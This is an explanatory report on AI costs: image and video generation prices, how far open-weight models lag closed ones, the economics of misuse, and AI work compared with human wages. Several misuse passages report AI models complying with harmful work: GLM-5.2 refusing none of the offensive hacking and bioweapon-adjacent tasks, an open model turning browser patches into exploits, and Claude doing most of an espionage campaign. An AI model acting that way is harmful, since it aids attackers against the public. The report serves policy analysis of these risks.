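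ARC Prize normally limits a run to $10,000 and doesn't average results over several runs. All 12 GPT-6 Astra runs in the table above exceeded that limit, and together they cost about $359,000 at list prices. In the standard set-up, the model did worse at low effort than with no reasoning, but with only one run per setting, the difference may be due to chance. ARC Prize accepts donations and free usage from AI companies, including those whose models it tests. It discloses this support and gives donors no control over its methods or results, but the support is harder to refuse when tests are expensive.

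A spending limit can also make a system look less capable than it is. The early o3 scored 75.7% within the $10,000 limit and 87.5% at 46 times the limit, so an evaluator who could afford only the smaller run would have underestimated what a richer user could get from the same model. Gundlach and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators publish the cost and computing resources behind each score.

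They also warn that access to the best performance may become concentrated among organisations with large budgets. Publishing a model's weights doesn't remove this inequality, because each user still has to pay for inference. For a similar reason, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, expects rapid growth in inference during use to make open-weight models somewhat less important. If Denain is right, each advantage will be temporary, but a user with a large budget could still get every new capability first.

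## Image, audio and video generation

Token prices and benchmark scores are poor measures of the cost and quality of generated images, speech and video. Providers usually charge per image, per second of video or per minute of audio. Most prompts have no correct answer, so researchers judge quality mainly by asking people which of two results they prefer.

Even a price per image depends on the settings. OpenAI charges for image tokens, and customers of models such as *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* choose a quality setting that changes how many tokens an image takes. The price list for *GPT Image 1.5* starts at $0.009 for a low-quality square image. The September 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* lists the same model at $0.133 on the high setting, about 15 times as much.

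### Ratings from paired comparisons

Artificial Analysis shows people two images that different models made from the same prompt, without naming the models, and asks which they prefer. As Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* explains, it then fits all the votes at once with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a rating R:

**probability that viewers prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))**

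Models with equal ratings each win half the time, and a model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time. A researcher could therefore hold quality fixed with the threshold method, using a reference model's rating in place of a benchmark score.

The votes determine only the differences between ratings, so the scale needs a fixed point. Suppose the average is always kept at 1,000, and models A and B are rated 1,050 and 950. If a new model C beats A 64% of the time, C enters at 1,100, A falls to 1,000 and B falls to 900. A and B each lose 50 points although their images haven't changed. Midjourney v6 led an early version of the ranking with 1,176, according to *Image Generators in the Arena*, and its rating was 874 in September 2026. Artificial Analysis now fixes one model, FLUX.2 dev, at 1,000, which stops new entrants from lowering the whole scale.

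The gaps between models' ratings can still change. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis had GPT Image 1.5 and HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 tied at 1265. By September their ratings were 1105 and 1020, which means viewers would prefer GPT Image 1.5 about 62% of the time. New prompts and new voters can each change the gap. Artificial Analysis' *Image Model Comparisons* describes ratings that include public votes from before 2026, while the current method counts only a private panel's votes on current prompts.

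Artificial Analysis also replaces prompts every month and retires those on which the higher-rated model no longer wins reliably. This keeps the ratings useful for comparing new models but biases a price series based on them. Once cheap models match expensive ones on simple product photos, those prompts are retired and no longer help the cheap models' ratings. The price of a simple image can therefore fall faster than the ratings imply.

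### The cost of a diffusion image

Many image generators use diffusion. The model starts with random noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by the prompt, until only a picture is left. To a first approximation:

**cost of an image = number of steps × cost of a step**

Each step processes the whole image. If a model has 12 billion parameters and divides the image into 4,096 patches, a step takes about 2 × 12 billion × 4,096 = 98 trillion operations. The H200 in the earlier examples, at $3 an hour and half its rated 8-bit speed, would take about 0.1 seconds per step. A thousand images would cost about $4.10 with 50 steps and $0.33 with four, excluding smaller costs such as processing the prompt.

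Large batches make text generation much cheaper but save little here, because the accelerator already applies each weight it reads to thousands of patches. The main ways to save are to take fewer steps and to do less computation in each step.

Step distillation reduces the number of steps a diffusion model needs to generate a sample. A student model learns to do in one step what its teacher does in two, then becomes the teacher for the next round. In *Progressive Distillation for Fast Sampling of Diffusion Models* (2022), Salimans and Ho went from 8,192 steps to four in 11 halvings without losing much visible quality. The practical saving was smaller, because other methods already needed far fewer than 8,192 steps.

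The September ratings give an idea of how much quality the fast versions lose. The middle column is calculated from the gap in ratings:

| Full model and fast version | Viewers who would prefer the full model | Price per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Large and Turbo | 66% | not listed |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Turbo | 52% | $65 and $40 |
| FLUX.1 dev and schnell | 55% | $25 and $3 |
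| FLUX.2 dev and Flash | 52% | $12 and $5 |
| Cosmos3-Super and its four-step version | 52% | $40 and not listed |

By default, the published code for FLUX.1 runs 50 steps with dev and four with schnell, and schnell costs about an eighth as much as dev. Fast versions can also be better than the original. SDXL Lightning is rated 42 points higher than Stable Diffusion XL and costs about a fifth as much.

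Compression reduces the computation in each step. The original Stable Diffusion compressed a 512 × 512 image, which has 786,432 colour values, into a grid of 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer. The model denoised this grid, and a decoder then converted the result into pixels. NVIDIA's Sana compresses images further, to 1,024 patches for a 1,024 × 1,024 image, which would cut the computation per step in the example at least four-fold. Its successor, Sana Sprint, also takes one to four steps instead of 20. It costs $1.50 per 1,000 images, but its rating of 753 is below that of OpenAI's 2023 model, DALL·E 3. Strong compression tends to lose fine detail, such as small text.

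### Why video costs so much more

A video model usually denoises many frames together so that objects stay consistent from one frame to the next. The number of patches grows in proportion to duration, frame rate and pixels per frame, but the computation can grow faster. In a standard design, the attention step compares every patch with every other one, so its computation grows with the square of the number of patches.

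In each layer, attention takes about 4 × width × patches operations per patch, where width is the number of values the model stores for each patch. Everything else takes about 24 × width². The two are equal when the number of patches is six times the width, so for a width of 5,120:

**cost of a step ∝ patches × (1 + patches / 30,720)**

If each patch covers 16 × 16 pixels and four frames, the relative costs are:

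| Clip | Patches | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds, 720p, 24 frames a second | 108,000 | 1 |
| 10 seconds, or 48 frames a second | 216,000 | 3.6 |
| 1080p | 243,000 | 4.4 |
| 10 seconds and 1080p | 486,000 | 17 |
| 10 seconds, 1080p and 48 frames a second | 972,000 | 65 |

Developers can avoid much of this growth by limiting attention to nearby patches, or by generating a small video and enlarging it. List prices rise more slowly than the figures in the table. OpenAI charges by the second, so a clip twice as long costs twice as much. Its Sora 2 Pro costs $0.30 a second at 720p and $0.70 at 1080p, which is 2.3 times as much for 2.25 times as many pixels. Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash costs about $0.03 a second at 360p and about $0.30 at 4K, which has 36 times as many pixels, according to eesel AI's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash pricing*.

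eesel AI recommends making drafts at 360p and re-rendering only the best one. If one 10-second clip in ten is good enough, making all ten at 4K costs $30, while ten drafts and one final version cost $6. The saving depends on the final version keeping whatever made the draft good.

### Prices at roughly equal quality

The September 2026 ratings put old and new image models on one scale, so they allow a rough version of the threshold method. Each row starts with the price of a reference model:

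| Reference model and rating | First price per 1,000 images | Later lowest prices | Average fall to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 (776) | $40, September 2023 | $3, August 2024; $1.70, February 2025 | 2.9-fold a year |
| FLUX.1 pro (890) | $50, August 2024 | $14, July 2025; $5, December 2025; $3, July 2026 | 3.9-fold a year |
| GPT Image 1, high quality (1010) | $167, April 2025 | $30, September 2025; $20, January 2026; $10, July 2026 | 7.3-fold a year |

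As with text models, prices fell faster for newer levels of quality. But the table pairs each model's release date with its listed price in September 2026, so it misses any price changes in between. The $0.167 price for a high-quality GPT Image 1 picture matches the one in The Rogue Marketing's *OpenAI API Updates and Pricing October 2025* (2025). Other prices are less certain. Imagen 3, for example, is listed at $0.04 an image in the September data but at $0.03 on an old Google price list that Apidog copied.

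Small differences in rating can also change the date at which a series falls below a given price. A fast version of FLUX.2 dev came out in December 2025 at $8 per 1,000 images, with a rating 12 points below GPT Image 1's. That gap is within the margin of error, and counting this model would bring the third series below $10 seven months earlier.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* has October 2026 ratings for video models that animate a picture and add sound. Google's Veo 3.1 came out in January at $24 a minute. The lowest price for a model rated at least as high fell to $14.40 in April, $10.80 in June, $4.80 in July and $2.55 in October, when Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3 Max. That is a 9-fold fall in nine months, or about 20-fold a year. FLUX 3 Max runs at 720p, so a buyer who needs 1080p would have to pay more.

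The choice of starting model affects the result even more. Veo 3.1 Fast came out the same month at $7.20, with a rating only 11 points lower. Starting from that price, the fall is 2.8-fold, or about 4-fold a year. In June, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* listed Sora 2 Pro at $30 a minute and the standard Sora 2 at $6, with nearly equal ratings. Some of the apparent decline in video prices therefore reflects price gaps between products on sale at the same time.

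Text-to-video prices have also fallen a long way. Kling 3.0 cost $20.16 a minute in August, according to Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, and half as much by October. In November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* listed Pika H3 Flex at $2.10 with a rating of 1124. Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* fixes Kling 3.0's rating at 1000, so viewers would prefer Pika H3 Flex to it about two-thirds of the time.

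No reliable constant-quality price series exists for transcription or speech synthesis, although the OECD's broader index includes audio models. OpenAI's Whisper cost $0.006 per minute of speech in October 2025, according to The Rogue Marketing. In 2026, OpenAI charges the same for gpt-4o-transcribe and $0.003 for its mini version. Researchers could hold quality constant by choosing a set of recordings and a maximum share of wrong words. Without error rates for both models on the same recordings, it is unclear whether the $0.003 price is a saving at equal quality or reflects lower accuracy.

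Speech prices are hard to compare because they use different units and cover different work. The Rogue Marketing lists OpenAI's price for speech synthesis as $15 per million characters, or about 1.4 cents a minute at 900 characters a minute. Google charges 3.15 cents a minute for speech from one of its models, but that price also covers generating the words.

### When viewers can barely tell the difference

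Preference ratings still separate the best image models, but realism may be close to its limit. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* (Epoch AI, 2026), Emberson and Das found that US adults identified images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, compared with 54% for models released since 2025. The 54% rate is no better than guessing if people also mistake 54% of real photographs for AI images.

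Other studies have also found that people are poor at telling AI-generated images from real ones. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues) found a success rate of 62% over about 287,000 judgements. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people averaged 54% on a set of deliberately difficult examples.

Once people are only guessing, a more realistic model can't do better on this test. A buyer who needs only realism then pays the price of the cheapest model that passes. Preference ratings still measure other qualities, such as accurate text, clear diagrams and whether the image matches a complicated prompt. The price of an image that passes for a photograph can therefore fall much faster than the price of the image that viewers like best. The Epoch AI study can't show how fast, because Midjourney sold its early models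 without a price per image.

A convincing image can also cost more than its list price, because someone may have to pick it out from several attempts. Kellogg Insight's *Are we any good at spotting AI fakes* describes an experiment in which people were much better at spotting AI images when nobody had selected the images beforehand. Suppose an image costs 1 cent, one in four is convincing, and someone earning $20 an hour spends five seconds checking each. A convincing image then costs about 15 cents, including 11 cents for the person's time. A 10-fold fall in the price of an image would save less than a quarter of the total, while a model that produced a convincing image every time would save three-quarters.

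The standard also depends on the viewer. *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that researchers at the Australian National University had trained people to recognise AI-generated faces by six characteristics, in some cases with near-perfect accuracy. A cheap image that convinces ordinary viewers could still fail with trained ones, so the price of a "convincing" face could depend on who is judging it.

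## How soon a capability becomes cheap, and what that does to misuse

When a capability first appears, usually only one or two companies sell it, at a high price and on their own terms. Three later events widen access to it. Recent estimates suggest that an open-weight model matches the capability after about three to ten months, depending on the test, that a model that fits on one consumer graphics card matches it after about six to twelve months, and that its price falls to a hundredth of the original after roughly one and a half to three years.

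### The wait for an open-weight model

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December. Raschka took each open-weight model's score on an Artificial Analysis index built for comparisons over time, then found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

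The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, compared with 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1 at their releases. The lag then grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out. If that took four months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag would reach six months.

Other researchers have measured the lag differently. Epoch AI averages it over time on an index that combines many benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to compare the length of the tasks that models can complete. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) compares models on 18 separate benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17, eight of which have private questions. Two studies cover only cybersecurity: *How Far Behind the Frontier are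 Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for Epoch AI.

| Study | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall index, on one day | 3 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall index, average | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall index, average since January | 4 |
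| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 |
| Dborin, June 2026 | Average of 18 benchmarks | just under 5 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

The gap between results on public and private benchmarks suggests that public ones overstate the capability of open-weight models, probably because of contamination. But the private benchmarks may also test harder skills, and the comparison has only about 110 data points.

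The measured lag also depends on the index. Dborin found that the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index had been shrinking since mid-2024, and that a straight line through the data would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't trust this forecast, because the average lag across all 18 benchmarks had stayed flat. Raschka measured the lag on a related index on 3 December 2026 and found that it was three months.

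Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed ones on longer tasks. On AISI's 70 short cybersecurity tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

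A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If progress sped up and the lag stayed the same, that ratio would grow.

### The wait for a model that runs at home

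A matching open-weight model may still need a rack of expensive accelerators. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long it takes for the same performance to fit on one gaming card. The limit is the card's memory:

**memory needed = weights + KV cache + about 2 GiB for other software**

At roughly 4 bits per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters needs 13.6 GiB for its weights (a GiB is about 7% larger than a GB). Epoch AI's total of 22.2 GiB, which also includes 6.6 GiB for the cache of a text of about 8,000 tokens, just fits on NVIDIA's RTX 4090. The newer RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters.

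Epoch AI then fitted one trend line to the best scores of models within these limits and another to the best scores of any model, and averaged the time between the lines:

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's overall index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, where people choose between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

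For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, just over seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

Epoch AI warned that the lag in real use may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. The longer lag on LM Arena, where users ask their own questions, fits that explanation. But small models were also catching up there, gaining 125 points a year while the best models gained 80.

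Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concluded that new frontier capabilities would probably be widely available and unrestricted within a year. That may be too strong for AI agents, which work with much longer texts. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, a 20,000-token text needs a 15 GiB cache, which would cut the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 from about 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. In NVIDIA's data, the median context at an agent's first response is 30,000 tokens, and the cache for that would take up about 24 of the card's 29.8 GiB. More compact caches would leave more room for the model, and a user who accepts slow output can keep part of a larger model in the computer's ordinary memory.

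The memory shortage of 2026 makes running models at home more expensive, because graphics cards need a lot of memory and AI data centres are competing for the supply. Nearly all the cost of local use is upfront. Someone who uses a $2,500 card for an hour a day over three years pays about $2.30 per hour of use, plus electricity. If the shortage doubled the card's price, the cost would be about $4.60 per hour, plus electricity. Renting the same model from a host would often be cheaper, but the host can see what its customers do.

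The shortage could also lengthen the lag. Epoch AI names better consumer cards as one reason the lag is short, and the move from the RTX 4090 to the 5090 raised the limit on model size by almost half. If memory prices discourage card makers from adding more memory, small models will have to improve through better training alone. People who already own a suitable card can still download each new model for free.

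### The wait for a 100-fold fall in price

If the price of a capability falls F-fold a year, the time until it costs a hundredth as much is:

**months = 12 × ln 100 / ln F**

| Assumed decline | Time to a hundredth of the price |
|---|---|
| 40% a year (Zhu) | 9 years |
| 5-fold a year | 2.9 years |
| 10-fold a year | 2 years |
| 13-fold a year (Epoch AI's 2026 average) | 1.8 years |
| 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold after two years | 1.4 years |

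The 5- and 10-fold rates are the ends of the range that Gundlach and colleagues give for the best-value models. The last row uses Epoch AI's finding that prices fall fastest at first, so it is probably the best guide for a new capability. Zhu's rate describes the typical model on sale, so it is of little use for estimating what someone would pay if they can choose the cheapest model that works.

Much of the fall in price can come at once, when a cheap open-weight model matches an expensive one. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, or 45 times less. But GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, only 60% less than Opus 4.6 at $15.17. These figures use the developers' list prices and exclude harder tasks that either model sometimes failed.

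### Whether the leaders stay ahead

Falling costs help the leading developers as well as everyone else. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of more efficient training. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more people can reach it. The performance effect raises the level of performance that a given budget can buy, so the developers with the most money reach new capabilities first.

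A simple example shows both. Suppose a model's score is the base-10 logarithm of budget times efficiency, efficiency starts at 1 and rises 10-fold a year, and some capability needs a score of 10:

| Developer | Budget | Score at the start | Reaches 10 in | Score in year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | $1 billion | 9 | Year 1 | 15 |
| Smaller company | $10 million | 7 | Year 3 | 13 |
| Individual | $10,000 | 4 | Year 6 | 10 |

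The smaller company has a hundredth of the lab's budget, so at this rate it has to wait two years for the cost to fall 100-fold. By the time the individual reaches the level where the lab started, the lab has advanced five points.

Pilz and colleagues start by assuming that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new techniques, and that developers use only models they have trained themselves. In practice, the leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep some techniques secret, which widens their lead. But when a developer releases a model's weights, everyone else can immediately use the model without paying to train it.

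The lead also shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now buys almost nothing on that task. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that something similar will happen to AI in general. They use a formula for a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

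**loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)**

Here C is the effective training compute. Because the exponent is small, each further 10-fold increase in compute removes only about 30% of the loss above 1.7. The paper compares a developer that always spends $1,000 with a leader that starts at $1,000 and raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year. Better hardware and algorithms help both equally. The formula gives these results:

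| Year | Leader's budget | Leader's advantage in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $196 billion | 0.03 |

The advantage peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader's budget keeps growing.

*Meek Models* and Pilz and colleagues both expect ceilings to shrink the lead, but they disagree, mostly about whether small differences in loss still matter. They could matter a lot on long tasks. If every step must succeed and errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 32-step task 72% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it 19% of the time. *Meek Models* also finds that the leader's advantage lasts longer when a task has more steps. Its formula describes learning to predict a fixed body of human text, and the paper leaves open whether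 it applies to models that learn from data they generate themselves or from reinforcement learning, which most leading models now use.

The evidence so far doesn't show a general convergence. In *Meek Models*, the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were catching up with the best overall on MMLU-Pro, but a comparison by model size was inconclusive. Open-weight models have continued to lag by three to five months on average. This lag doesn't test convergence directly, because companies such as Moonshot spend far more than $1,000 on a model. But it fits the account in Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, that closed models keep reaching more valuable tasks and open models then make those tasks much cheaper.

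### When cheap attempts matter

A lower price increases misuse most where an attacker can make many attempts and needs only a few to succeed. An attempt pays if:

**probability of success × gain > cost of the attempt**

If a successful scam brings in $500 and each attempt costs $1, at least one in 500 must succeed for the scammer to break even. At one cent per attempt, one in 50,000 is enough. The scammer can then afford to approach people who are very unlikely to be fooled, or to hold a long personal conversation with each target.

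Repeated attempts are also useful for finding software flaws, because a computer can often check automatically whether a suspected flaw is real. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of finding a flaw, 200 attempts have an 87% chance of finding at least one. At $5 an attempt, that costs $1,000, or $10 after a 100-fold fall in price. Software makers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes for a widely used browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Defenders can run the same searches at the same prices, often with better access to the code, but they also have to write a repair and get users to install it.

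Other kinds of harm depend much less on the price of AI. If a project needs $100,000 of equipment, materials and skilled labour and $1,000 of AI use, making the AI 100 times cheaper cuts the total cost by about 1%. The risk of detection also limits repeated attempts. Someone who has a 1% chance of being caught on each attempt has only a 37% chance of avoiding detection over 100 attempts.

AI could still increase these harms by replacing scarce skill. The risk then depends mostly on when a capable model becomes available without safeguards, because its price would be trivial to someone willing to spend $100,000. Controls on physical inputs can help even after the knowledge has spread. For biological weapons, Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

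### Safeguards and the time defenders gain

A company that hosts a model can monitor its use, block dangerous requests, ban customers and fix safeguards that fail. None of this works on a downloaded copy. Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often undo this training easily. Some models refuse very little to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology, and the model refused none of them.

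Open weights also let users keep their data private, adapt a model to their own needs and rely on it not to change, and some safety research requires access to the weights. According to Mozilla, which supports open models, US policymakers debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

Open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, which gives defenders time to use the closed models before attackers have similar ones without safeguards. AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity was six to ten months for most of 2025, but only four to seven by mid-2026. Suppose defenders need two months to find the flaws that a new model can exploit and three more to get repairs installed. They would finish a month before attackers get a similar model if the lag is six months, but a month after if it is four. Developers can give defenders more time by letting them use a model before its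 public release or by delaying publication of its weights.

Once an open-weight model catches up with closed models, the cost of running it gives defenders little extra time. At list prices, a 100-million-token run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

Restricting access to powerful closed models can still keep a capability out of reach for several months, though not for good. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, therefore goes too far in arguing that restrictions no longer achieve much because freely available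 models have caught up. (Mythos Preview was a closed model whose hacking skills caused alarm in April 2026.)

### What compute-based rules miss

Some proposed rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Pilz and colleagues favour oversight of the largest training runs because new dangerous capabilities will probably appear there first. But they expect it to address the most severe risks only for a time, because a fixed limit covers the first model with a capability but not later models that reach it with less computation.

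Suppose the limit is 10^25 operations, a level that GPT-4 was the first to pass, and a new capability takes 10^26. If the computation needed falls 3-fold a year, the capability drops below the limit after 2.1 years. At 16-fold a year, the median in the later analysis of catch-up progress, it takes ten months. Lowering the limit each year would keep the capability covered, but the limit would then apply to more and more developers, including small companies and universities.

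A training limit also misses capability that comes from elsewhere:

- A distilled model may need little training computation of its own.
- Longer reasoning or more attempts can raise a model's performance after training ends.
- Specialised models can be dangerous at a small size. Pilz and colleagues note that the protein model AlphaFold took only about 10^20 operations, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, and that similar tools could help in developing biological weapons.

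Cloud companies can watch for suspicious use of large clusters, which would still help against attacks that need thousands of copies of a model, but they can't see a model running on someone's own graphics card.

### Incidents in 2026

Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and September 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the share who had experienced a cyber incident has not detectably increased since Claude Fable 5 launched in June. If cheap AI were already causing a wave of attacks on ordinary people, surveys like these should begin to show it.

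This is evidence against a sudden large rise, but a poll can easily miss a small one. If each poll had asked 1,000 people and 10% had reported an incident in June, the share would have needed to reach nearly 13% in September to stand out from sampling error. Polls of individuals also miss attacks on companies and governments, and people don't always know that someone has stolen their data.

The polls also can't show what happens once a model as good at hacking as Fable 5 is available without safeguards, because probably nobody could download such a model when the September poll took place. In October, the best open-weight model on Barry's cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, and it only matched closed models from April or earlier.

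Scams were already very common. *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (AP-NORC, 2026) is a US poll from June in which 17% of adults also said they had lost money to a scam. A single poll can't show how many of these attempts involved AI, or whether AI made them more successful.

Security specialists saw AI changing how attackers worked before they saw much change in the results. Sanabria (2026) wrote in September, in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, that criminals were using AI to improve scam emails, copy websites and carry out parts of attacks. Sanabria had seen no increase in attacks that used previously unknown flaws, and suggested that criminals didn't need them because old, unrepaired flaws still worked well. If so, cheaper searches for new flaws would have little effect until defenders repaired more of the old ones.

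More sophisticated attackers have gone further. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in late 2025, in which AI did almost all the work, and a suspected Chinese operation against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, sells cybersecurity services and so has an interest in emphasising the threat. The 2025 attackers used Anthropic's model, Claude. Because Anthropic hosted the model, it could detect the misuse and ban the accounts, but hosting did not prevent the misuse.

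The evidence became more worrying in October 2026, after Epoch AI's polls. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a rush of reports of critical software flaws that people called "Black October", and sees it as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Lambert also cites a report that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. More reported flaws don't necessarily mean more attacks, since defenders report more flaws when they find and repair more of them. The rise also doesn't show that open-weight models were responsible.

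A poll in early 2027 would be a better test of the effect of open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5's overall score in November 2026, although it may still be behind in cybersecurity.

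## The cost of AI work compared with human wages

The cost of having a person do a task is the hours it takes multiplied by the hourly cost of employing that person, including benefits and taxes. The cost of having an AI do it is the price of inference, including failed attempts, plus the cost of the time people spend reviewing and correcting the result. Wages can therefore make up much of the AI's cost, and using a very cheap model can still cost more than paying an expensive worker to do the task.

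### The break-even wage

Suppose a task takes a person h hours. Reviewing the AI's version takes r hours, the reviewer accepts it with probability p, and correcting a rejected version takes f hours. If inference costs M and everyone involved costs W an hour:

- cost of the person = W × h
- expected cost of the AI = M + W × (r + (1 − p) × f)

The AI is cheaper if M is less than W × (h − r − (1 − p) × f). The part in brackets is the human time that the AI saves, so:

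**break-even wage = inference cost / hours of human work saved**

The AI is cheaper than any worker who costs more than this per hour. If it saves no time, it is more expensive at any wage, even when inference is free.

For example, take a report that an analyst who costs $60 an hour could write in five hours, for $300. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. An attempt with 200,000 tokens of input and 100,000 of output costs $5.60, leaving out cached text. Suppose the agent needs two attempts, the analyst reviews the second for an hour, and there is a 40% chance that it needs two hours of corrections:

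| Item | Analyst's hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, two attempts | none | $11.20 |
| Review | 1 | $60 |
| Corrections, on average | 0.8 | $48 |
| Total | 1.8 | $119.20 |

The AI saves 3.2 hours, so it breaks even at a wage of $3.50 an hour. Inference is only 9% of the AI's total cost. A 13-fold fall in the price of inference would cut the total by about $10, while halving the time spent on review and corrections would cut it by $54.

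### GDPval

The most detailed study to price both AI and human work is an early one from OpenAI, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It collected tasks, such as writing legal documents or building spreadsheets, from professionals in 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared AI models' work with a human expert's without being told which was which. The expert took 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at median wages. Reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes, worth $86.

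Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how many times cheaper the models were than the expert. The simplest ratio counts only inference. The other two add review and assume that the expert redoes the whole task if the model's work isn't better than the expert's own, either after one attempt or after as many as it takes:

| Model | Work rated better than the expert's | Inference only | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
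|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o has by far the largest cost advantage over the expert when only inference is counted, but it is the only model that costs more than the expert once review and rework are included. GPT-5's inference cost about $0.76 a task, but the total with one attempt was $307, nearly all of it for the expert's time.

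A model has to beat the expert on about 24% of tasks to break even, because reviewing its work costs 24% as much as having the expert do the task. A lower wage hardly changes this threshold, since it also reduces the cost of the review. Based on average times, GPT-5 saves about 49 minutes of work per task, so it saves money if the expert's wage is above roughly 94 cents an hour.

GPT-5 is more than a year old, and a newer model would presumably win more often. But even a model that always won would be only 4.2 times cheaper than the expert if each review still cost $86.

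The standard for rework is also strict. When other experts looked at the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but worse than the human's, and rated only about 29% of the losses as bad or catastrophic. If a buyer redid only those, GPT-5 would be about 2.4 times cheaper with one attempt. But about 3% of the losses were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. The calculation leaves out the damage if a reviewer misses one of these, as well as the cost of reviewing human work.

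### Software agents

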